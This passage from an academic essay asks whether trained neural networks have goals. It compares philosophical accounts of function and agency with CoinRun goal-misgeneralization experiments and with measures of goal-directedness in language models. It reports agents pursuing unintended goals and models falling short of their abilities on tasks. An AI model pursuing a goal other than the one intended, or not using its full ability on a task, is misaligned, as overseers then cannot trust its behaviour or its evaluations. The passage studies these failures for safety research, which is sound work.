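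The two views disagree about a frog that snaps at a pellet. On Millikan's view, the frog has made a mistake. On Neander's, it has correctly detected a small dark moving thing and is unlucky that the thing was a pellet. It would be mistaken if damaged eyesight made it snap at something large and pale. Millikan's answer seems better as an account of the frog's goal, because a frog with a stomach full of pellets has not got what it was after in any useful sense. Neander's is better for predicting what the frog will snap at next. More experiments on frogs would not settle the disagreement, since both sides already accept that frogs snap at pellets.

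### The coin at the end of the level

Engineers face a similar question about trained neural networks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

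After training, the network played the game well. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the network still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when a system stays competent in new conditions but seems to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the system gets stuck or acts ineffectively.

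An agent that goes to the end of the level could be seeking the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going past it every time.

| Candidate goal | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere | End wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes right | Goes to the coin | Goes wherever the coin is |
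| Reach the end wall | Goes right | Goes to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Goes right | Goes to the wall | Goes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Went right | Generally went to the wall | Went through every time |

Nagel's account cannot distinguish between these goals on the training levels. The agent reached the right-hand end of many different levels despite the obstacles, and each time it also reached the coin, so its behaviour was equally persistent and plastic with respect to both goals.

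Powers's test rules out the coin as the agent's goal once someone moves it, because the agent does little to correct for the change in the coin's relative position. But "keep moving right" is an odd goal, because it has no end state. It resembles the rising concentration that Marken and Powers took to be the goal of *E. coli*.

The selected-effect account gives a less clear answer, even if we assume that training counts as selection. One could argue that the function of the agent's movement was to get the coin, much as the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a sound, because the reward depended only on the coin. Reaching the end of a level without a coin would have earned nothing, and reaching a coin anywhere else would still have earned 10. But neither situation occurred in training. A network that looked for coins and a network that just went right would have earned the same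 reward on every level, so the rewards could not have favoured the one that looked for coins.

A selection theorist could reply that pumping would be the heart's function even if there had never been silent hearts. That is fair, and it allows her to say that the agent fails at its function when it runs past the coin, as the magnetotactic bacterium does when it swims up to the magnet. This is close to Millikan's view of the frog. Someone who followed Neander would ask which features of the screen the network had come to respond to, and would probably not mention the coin. So the history of training does not by itself pick out the designers' objective. Going right led to the coin, but we still have to decide which of the two to call the goal.

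Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. This was a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to find lines, but not if they wanted it to find yellow things. The training rewarded it only for finding things that were both yellow and lines, so we could not work out which the designers wanted even from a perfect record of the training.

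Looking inside the system does not guarantee a single answer either. Langosco and colleagues used a method that trains two parts together: an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward each situation is likely to lead to. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the end wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference. Yet the agent went straight through the wall. If the critic's estimates represented the agent's goal, the agent would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. The critic helps to train the actor but does not choose its moves, so the estimates are weak evidence of what the agent was pursuing.

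### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Langosco and colleagues also express the choice between candidate goals as a calculation. Let τ be a record of what the agent did and R a reward that it might be pursuing. The probability of R after seeing τ is then:

η(R given τ) ∝ p(τ given R) · η(R)

Here η(R) is the probability of R beforehand, and p(τ given R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave in that way. Suppose we start by thinking that the coin and the right-hand end are equally likely to be the goal. An agent pursuing either one would do the same thing on a training level, so the two probabilities remain equal even after 100,000 levels. Suppose also that an agent seeking the coin would run past it on 5 per cent of the test levels, and an agent seeking the right-hand end would do so on 90 per cent. A single run past the coin then makes the right-hand end 18 times as likely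 as the coin to be the goal.

Langosco and colleagues use a similar calculation to ask whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. They compare how well its behaviour fits an agent pursuing some reward with how well it fits a "device" that follows a fixed rule for each input. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the wrong square came from an agent, and 0.07 for a path imitating a system lost outside its one memorised route. These results show that the definition works in clear cases, but not that anyone can apply it to a large network. They acknowledge that sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes too large.

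The agent's preference for the right-hand end was also not absolute. An agent that ignored the coin would still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often their agent would miss an invisible coin. It missed the visible coin somewhat less often, which suggests that the coin had a small influence on it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, recommends caution about such small differences. Its standard agent did 3.63 per cent better than a comparison, but this may only mean that it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

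### Varying the correlated features

Besides moving the coin at test to see what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues moved it during training, which changed what agents learned. They found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000. An agent that always went right often missed the reward on those levels, so training could favour coin-seeking.

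Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level. The agent still learned to find it anywhere in the level.

A little variation in training is not always enough. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still headed for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large regions around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Apparently the corner still predicted the cheese's position well enough to be worth heading for, even after it had become unreliable.

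The agent in the 2023 paper used a method called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. It continued to learn on levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward there, and it learned to get the coin. From these levels the agent could learn that the coin was not always at the right-hand end, but not which of the two the designers cared about, because neither earned a reward. The method must therefore have had some other basis for preferring the coin. A designer who wanted agents to reach the right-hand end would have needed a method that preferred that instead.

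Experimenters can also separate a goal from a means to it. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless. Collecting keys led to opening chests in training, and Okasha would say that it is partly a matter of convention which of the two we call the goal. The two goals predict different behaviour when there are surplus keys, and the agent's behaviour fitted the goal of collecting keys.

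In each case, someone had to suspect that two features could occur separately before designing a level in which they did. A coin-seeking agent from the 2 per cent experiment might be following the coin's colour, its shape or its movement on the screen, and placing the coin at random does not distinguish between these. To find out which, an experimenter would have to change each one in turn, as Langosco and colleagues did with the yellow line. If the agent still went for a red coin but ignored a square one, that would be good evidence that it was following the shape.

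## What the accounts say of a trained network

The CoinRun agent had finished training when it ran past the coins, so its weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output, no longer changed. Most networks in everyday use also have weights that engineers fix after training. If such a network is a heuristic network, meaning that it applies learned rules without internal search, then whether it has a goal depends on which account we use, and often on whether we count its training as part of the system.

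### Two feedback loops

An image classifier receives a picture, produces a label and stops. The label does not affect the classifier's next input, so the classifier cannot correct a mistake. The frog's strike is similar, because a signal from the fly starts it but does not guide it. The classifier is plastic in a weak sense, since thousands of different pictures of pandas lead to the label "panda". But it cannot be persistent, because it takes only one step and so has no course to return to.

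A network that plays a video game is in a feedback loop, because each move changes the screen and the new screen is the network's next input. If an obstacle blocks the player, the network receives an image of the player stuck behind it and can respond with a jump. This is feedback even if the network's weights are fixed, because a thermostat's rule is fixed too.

It is less clear whether language models use negative feedback. Each word a model produces becomes part of its input for the next, but this loop is negative feedback only if it reduces some error. When a model writes a program, runs tests and edits the program until every test passes, the number of failed tests serves as the error. It is hard to say what the error would be when a model continues a story.

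Training is a separate loop, which acts on the weights. In supervised learning, each training input comes with the correct output, and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from it. Gradient descent then changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss most steeply:

s → s − η∇L

Here s stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small number that sets the step size. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)². The gradient is 2(w − 3), so with η = 0.1 each step moves w a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. Starting from 0, w moves to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.464. This is negative feedback with a set point of 3. It works like the integral thermostat, because the weight accumulates corrections and settles only when the error is zero.

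This loop ends when training ends. The classifier is then like a heater that follows a printed list of settings for different outdoor temperatures. Even if years of corrections have made the list excellent, the heater will not adjust when a window breaks and the room gets colder.

The two loops can support different goals. In CoinRun, the training loop strengthened whatever led to the coin, while the loop through the game kept the agent moving right despite the obstacles. The designers chose the reward, so the training loop's goal is theirs, just as a thermostat's goal of 20 degrees is the householder's. But nobody chose "keep moving right", so if that is a goal, it isn't one of the borrowed purposes Nahas complained about.

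### Whether gradient descent selects

On Garson's theory, a trait gets a function by spreading or lasting longer than others in the same population because of what it does. Training usually adjusts a single network, which has no offspring and no other networks to outlast, so whole networks do not meet Garson's requirement.

The connections inside a network might form a population that undergoes selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random weights at the start of training as the variation, and gradient descent as a highly directed form of selection that amplifies useful patterns. Garson also requires the members of a population to affect one another through a common resource, which could be the network's error. Suppose a network has two inputs, the first always 2 and the second always 1. It multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results, and the correct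 output is 1. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent stops when the first input contributes 0.8 of the output and the second 0.2. Without the first input, the second would have contributed all of it. Each connection therefore uses up error that would have strengthened the other.

This is a fair case for extending Garson's theory, but the theory fits only loosely. Both connections last until the end of training, with different strengths, so anyone applying the theory would have to say that a weight's value persists or vanishes, rather than the connection itself.

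Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, avoids the problem by dropping the population. He uses Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters and one target phrase. Someone who spun all the wheels every second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase. If each correct letter stayed in place once found, it would take about ten minutes. The example needs only one lock, which never reproduces. Arthur concludes that cumulative selection requires only that a system's features vary at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the states just before it.

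He argues that gradient descent meets these conditions. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, so the weights vary. They change quickly when the loss is large and slowly when it is small, so weights with a small loss last longer. The steps are small, so each set of weights stays close to the previous one.

Arthur considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation towards improvement. He replies that animal breeding also involves biased variation and still counts as selection. The comparison is not very close, because a breeder picks from puppies that already differ, whereas gradient descent computes which small change would reduce the loss and makes it, without having to produce worse networks and discard them. Weights can also stay much the same when the network performs poorly, because no small change would help.

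Arthur's conditions are also very broad. He applies them to a population's sex ratio and to the proportion of sunlight the earth reflects. Few people would say the earth's reflectivity has a function, so cumulative selection is probably not enough to give something a function.

A better argument for giving functions to parts of a network is based on how training changes weights, rather than on the word "selection". The gradient for a weight depends on how that weight affects the network's errors. If part of a classifier responds to pandas' ears, and training strengthened it because this response reduced errors, it is there because of what it does. It can also fail, for example if damage makes it respond to footballs. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that natural selection and learning from feedback are two ways for a feature to become stable because of its effects.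 On this view, learning can produce functions without being a kind of selection.

### Reinforcement learning and instrumental value

Butlin thinks a network needs more than functions to have a goal. He compares AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning. DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari video games at a human level by reinforcement learning. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, and after each action it received a numerical reward based on the score instead of the correct answer.

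AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for agency. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation it learned to output "panda" when the pattern occurs. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, so Butlin requires more for agency than Dretske did.

DQN estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves its estimate in the direction of this error:

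R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate half of the way. From a starting room, one door gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The other gives no reward but leads to a second room, where pressing a button gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. The first time the system presses the button, the error is 10 and its estimate for the button rises to 5. The next time it uses the second door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for that door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the first door can never exceed 1, so the system comes to prefer the second door, even though that door gives no reward itself.

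The feedback loop in this method reduces prediction error, much as the methylation loop in *E. coli* returns an enzyme's activity to its set point. The system gets more reward because it also tends to choose the action with the highest estimate.

For Butlin, the preference for the second door is what makes DQN an agent. On his "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
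2. That process is influenced by how its outputs affect its later inputs, and functions to promote a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

AlexNet fails the second condition. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training would not account for such an effect if there were one. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best usually fails it too, because its choices don't change the machines. A robot programmed to get through a maze fails the first condition because it has learned nothing.

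Butlin's view allows a system to have a goal without representing the outcome it is working towards. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many times, records the total reward that followed each action in each situation, and comes to prefer the actions with higher averages. It need not store anything about where an action leads, but it still learns to use the effects of its actions. It can therefore be an agent, and Butlin holds that all agents have goals.

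Fixing the weights does not change this verdict, because the network's outputs still come from the right kind of process. Butlin considers explaining actions by reasoning at the time of acting instead, but replies that this would not distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

A network's training history can also count against its being an agent. Engineers could record what DQN does in each situation and train a second network to copy it by supervised learning. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, even if it plays identically, because its own training did not depend on the results of its moves. This is hard to accept if the second network happens to end up with exactly the same weights, because two identical files would then differ in whether they had a goal. Millikan's definition might also give the copy's moves a function, if engineers reproduced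 them because the original moves had scored well. Butlin can correctly reply that he is explaining why the moves occur, and that the two networks have different histories, but this difference is irrelevant to predicting what the copy will do next.

### Language models before and after tuning

Language models first learn to predict the next word in text that people have written. During this pretraining, a wrong prediction does not change the text that follows, so the model cannot learn to use its effects on later inputs. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent. He says the same of a model that looks several words ahead only to predict the next word better.

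Developers often then tune these models by reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned this way, but does not say whether it is an agent. Under his conditions, that depends on what we count as one output. If an output is a whole reply, and the next prompt doesn't depend on it, the model is in the same position as the system with the slot machines. If an output is a single word, each word changes the input for the next one and the reward comes at the end, so the model can learn to choose early words for what they make possible later. The second description is at least as accurate, since the network runs once for each word or part of a word.

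The case is stronger when training covers several exchanges. Suppose a user asks about tax without naming a country. Asking which country they mean doesn't answer the question, so a rater who judged each reply separately might give it a low score. If the reward depended on the whole conversation, the model could learn to ask because the user's answer makes a good reply possible. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models are increasingly part of systems that use tools. A model that learned by reinforcement to use a search engine, and was rewarded for the final answer, would fit Butlin's conditions well.

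### Functions that involve the world

If a language model's only function is to predict words, its success is measured only against text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call word prediction the model's proximate function and argue that some models also have "ultimate" functions that depend on how the world is. They mainly ask whether a model's internal states and outputs can be about things in the world, and they do not claim that such models are agents.

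*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses the difficulty that language models have contact with the world only through what people have written. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and can still talk about it because they learned the word from others. But they agree that this is not enough, and that the model also needs a function it can fail to perform because of how the world is.

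Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model acquires the function of producing true statements through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's replies to the same prompt, a second system called a reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. The people are usually instructed to prefer truthful replies, so on this account training favours replies partly because they match the facts, and this gives the model its function. A model that often states falsehoods could still have this function, just as an animal can have the function of detecting predators and often raise false alarms.

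Identifying the network's function from its training raises the same problem as the frog and the fly. True replies pleased the raters, and replies that pleased the raters got high scores, so the function could be to tell the truth, to please raters or to get a high score. Where the three always went together, we cannot determine from the training which it was. Where raters believed a confident falsehood, it scored high because they approved of it, which makes truth the weaker candidate. If truth is still the function because the developers wanted it, then the function comes from the developers' purpose, as a can opener's does.

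Coelho Mollo and Millière think a prompt can also supply a function, which lasts only as long as the prompt does. A prompt might give the names of several colours with the numbers computers use to display them, then ask for the numbers for cyan. The right answer depends on what cyan looks like. The weights do not change, but some research suggests that the network's processing of the examples is equivalent to a form of gradient descent.

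They are less sure that training is selection. They suggest that developers select models about as much as people select other artefacts, and that learning may be enough in any case. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the connection between a representation and the thing it refers to is the one that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

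### Adapting to different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that links situations to its actions, if those actions had different effects. The test is to change the effects and see whether the policy changes. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

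Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on slippery ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is after cheese will start to choose left once it has had enough trials to find out. It should also switch if the experimenter instead changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chooses.

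A thermostat fails this test, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. Ashby's homeostat should pass, because it changes its own settings when someone reverses a connection. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They conclude that the agent is the thermostat together with the process that created it, not the thermostat alone.

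On these accounts, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by itself, but the policy and its training together are, because together they adapt when actions have different effects. Suppose someone swaps the buttons for "left" and "right" in the game CoinRun. A policy with fixed weights would presumably keep pressing the button that used to move the character right. If training continued, the weights would change until the policy pressed the other one.

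Butlin and Kenton's team thus disagree about a frozen game-playing network, though both trace its goal-directedness to how it came about. Butlin treats the history as a past cause of what the network does now. Kenton and colleagues include the training in the system, to ask what it would have done in other circumstances. They also seem to disagree about AlexNet, which Butlin denies is an agent. If someone had swapped the labels for pandas and cats before training, AlexNet would have learned to give the opposite answers. AlexNet with its training therefore adapts to what its outputs lead to, and appears to pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

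It can be unclear whether a language model with fixed weights has a fixed policy. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when told that their actions will have different effects. A language model told that the buttons have been swapped may also press the other one, with the same weights as before. Its response to the same screen has changed, but the rule that determines its response from the screen and the message together has not. Anyone who denies that this is adaptation has to explain how a person's response to the same message is different. One answer is that the message also changes the person's brain, but the conversation kept in a model's input plays a similar role.

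The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. In an actor-critic system like the one that learned CoinRun, Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents, because a change in the game alters the critic's estimates directly but alters the actor's moves only through the critic. If the model leaves out the critic, the method identifies one agent, which seeks the reward.

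Abel and colleagues cite this dependence on the choice of variables to support their claim that agency is relative to a reference frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and proposes looking for it in how the system processes information. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, at least for a frozen network. When someone swaps the buttons, the system adapts if it includes the training as well as the weights, but not if it is the weights alone. Both are facts about the game and the network, and the observer only chooses which to ask about.

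### Networks that do not maintain themselves

*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) quotes three conditions for agency that Xabier Barandiaran and others set out in 2009. A system must define its own individuality, be the active source of what it does in its environment, and regulate this activity in relation to certain norms. A trained network might be active in the required sense, but engineers decide where it begins and ends and choose the loss or reward that its norms come from. Its activity produces neither the storage for its weights nor the electricity it runs on. On the self-maintenance view, it has no goal of its own, however it was trained.

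No part of a trained network makes another part, and its weights would last just as long on a disk if nobody ever used them. One could reply that a useful network helps to keep itself running, because people pay to use it and the money pays for its computers. Many living things also depend on others, but even bacteria that can survive only inside a host build and repair their own parts.

A better reply starts with a network that might meet the self-maintenance conditions, or come close. It runs a small online shop, and a program uses its earnings to rent computers and replace faulty copies of its weights. A second network with the same weights runs an identical shop, but its owner pays the bills. Both respond to a late delivery by finding another supplier, and for the same internal reasons. It would be strange if only the first were trying to get the goods delivered. A self-maintenance theorist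 can answer that failure matters only to the first, because it would shut down if it made no money. That may be a good reason to say that only the first has something at stake, but it does not help explain how either network responds to the late delivery.

The table applies each account to three networks with fixed weights.

| Account | Image classifier | Game-playing network trained by reinforcement | Language model trained only to predict text |
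|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No loop once training ends | Has a loop through the game | Its words return as input, but often without a clear set point |
| Persistence and plasticity | Plastic at most | Can be both | Depends on the task |
| Garson's selected effects | Functions only if connections count as a population | Same as for the classifier | Same as for the classifier |
| Butlin | Functions but no goals | Has goals | Functions but no goals |
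| Kenton and colleagues, weights alone | Not an agent | Generally not an agent | Unclear if it adapts to what a prompt tells it |
| Kenton and colleagues, weights and training | Apparently an agent | An agent | Apparently an agent |
| Self-maintenance | No goal of its own | No goal of its own | No goal of its own |

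## Whether such goals can serve as intent

If a game-playing network has a goal, it does not follow that the network intends anything. For AI researchers to separate a system's intent from its competence, a claim about its intent has to meet four requirements:

1. It distinguishes a failed attempt from a different aim. One courier may fail to deliver a parcel because he gets lost, and another because he keeps it.
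2. It predicts what the system will do in new situations.
3. People can find out whether it is true before the system does any harm.
4. It identifies something that people can change. A better map would help the lost courier, but it would not make the thief honest.

### How the accounts meet the requirements

The negative-feedback account works well for a thermostat. We can use the set point to tell when a weak heater is falling short of its target and to predict how the thermostat will respond to new weather. An investigator can find the set point by disturbing the room's temperature, and the householder can change it with the dial. The account is harder to apply to a trained network, which need not contain a separate reference value for anyone to read or reset. Powers's test would show that the CoinRun agent does not control its distance from the coin, but only if someone thought to move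 the coin in time.

Persistence and plasticity are easy to measure before a system is deployed. But on CoinRun's training levels they fitted two goals equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, so nobody could have used them to predict what the agent would do once the coin moved. They also describe behaviour without identifying what produces it, so they don't show an engineer what to change.

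A history of selection sets a standard that a system can fail to meet, but the failure doesn't show whether the system was unable to meet it or had a different aim. If an agent's function is to get the coin, an agent that cannot see coins fails at its function, and so does one that sees them and runs past. Functions can also predict behavior poorly, since the magnetotactic bacterium swims toward the bar magnet whatever its ancestors gained from swimming. The account does give engineers something to correct, because they can inspect and change the training. Butlin's account has similar strengths and weaknesses. It implies that a network trained by reinforcement has goals, but leaves open which ones.

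Kenton and colleagues' test is about prediction, but it usually identifies an agent only when applied to the training process and the weights together, so it is little help in predicting what frozen weights will do. Self-maintenance theorists may be right that a trained network has no goal of its own, but this doesn't help with any of the four requirements.

A goal representation would meet all four requirements, if researchers could find it. They could compare it with the system's beliefs to see whether a mistake came from a false belief or the wrong goal. They could also predict behaviour from the goal and beliefs together, and edit the goal before anyone used the system. But a heuristic network may contain no such representation.

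Under Dennett's intentional stance, we attribute goals solely on the basis of how well they predict behavior. But we attribute beliefs and desires together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. A courier who goes to the wrong house may have misread the address, or he may want to burgle the house. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same predictions, and that there may be no fact about which is right.

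### A weak aim or a weak ability

Imagine two mice, each at the centre of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be at either end, and each mouse makes one move per trial. One mouse always goes where it smells cheese, but its nose is wrong one time in five. The other has a perfect nose but is half-hearted. It goes for the cheese in only 60 per cent of trials and otherwise picks a direction at random.

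Both mice move towards the cheese in 80 per cent of trials. One has a poor nose. The other is half-hearted and pursues the cheese in only 60 per cent of trials, but it moves at random in the rest and so goes the right way in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of them. Lee and McShea's formula for persistence gives each mouse a score of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The first mouse falls short of 1 because its ability is weak, and the second because its aim is weakly held. An experimenter could tell them apart by using stronger-smelling cheese, which would help only the mouse with the poor nose.

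### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how much better someone could predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

This requires a model of what something with the goal would do, and the model should allow for imperfect pursuit. MacDermott and his co-authors use a utility function, U, to score outcomes. For every average score that a policy could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. These are the maximum entropy policies for U. They then choose the one that best predicts the system's actual policy, π:

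MEG = max over q of the average, under π, of Σ [log q(action given situation) − log(1/n)]

Here q is a maximum entropy policy, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. The logarithms are natural.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best predictor is the policy of moving towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the first term averages 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

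The mouse with the poor nose and the half-hearted mouse both score 0.19, so this measure doesn't distinguish aim from ability either. A mouse that moved away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because it is just as predictable. MacDermott et al. note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the rewarded area from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each version. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. They also used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour. That score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, and a goal of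 reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

They also proved a result that could help people find a goal before it causes harm. If an agent can affect a later outcome only through certain earlier states, it scores at least as highly for those states as for the outcome. An agent pursuing an outcome next week will therefore show signs of it in the states it affects tomorrow. But this also means the score can't distinguish a means from an end.

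The measure depends heavily on which outcomes an investigator considers. Any policy that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. The measure also covers only the situations a system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they end up in different parts of a maze. The measure is therefore a poor basis for predictions about new situations, unless someone also tests the system in them.

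### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate aim from ability by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

The first mouse has a poor nose and cannot do better than 0.8, so its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The half-hearted mouse could reach the cheese every time, so its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The formula gives the right answer for both if the investigator knows what each mouse can do.

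Everitt and his co-authors gave language models tasks with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- In the information-gathering task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was inaccurate.
- In the cognitive-effort task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
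- In the plan-and-execute task, it also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.
- The combined task added the measuring to the rest.

They tested each necessary ability separately. For example, they asked a model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers that a model with those errors would build if it always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. This gave the best performance its abilities allowed.

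They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall slightly short on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any more.

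GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they got lower scores for goal-directedness on that task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to make an effort improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores now matter mainly as a test of the method.

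The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If the half-hearted mouse were equally half-hearted in a separate test of its sense of smell, it would score 0.8 there, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it was doing its best with the cheese. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the drop in effort on the larger tasks supports the assumption. Their argument is reasonable, although the drop does not rule out some lack of effort on the small tasks too.

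They also measured only how far a model pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, in which case a model that takes a single measurement could be strongly pursuing brevity rather than weakly pursuing tall towers. A score below 1 therefore doesn't show what else the model might be pursuing.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside the model instead of testing its abilities separately. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, text descriptions of mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, but adding a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves in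 those mazes took it closer to the key.

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on that map. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal, and an account of intent has to distinguish the two.

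This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Two of the four possible moves often lead towards a given square, so some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, about 83 per cent of the model's moves were correct on the reconstructed map, compared with 87 per cent in the real maze. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the figure for the map was lower because they reduced the model's imprecise information about the goal to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several possible squares, but this also makes almost any move more likely to count as correct.

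### Objections to measuring goals

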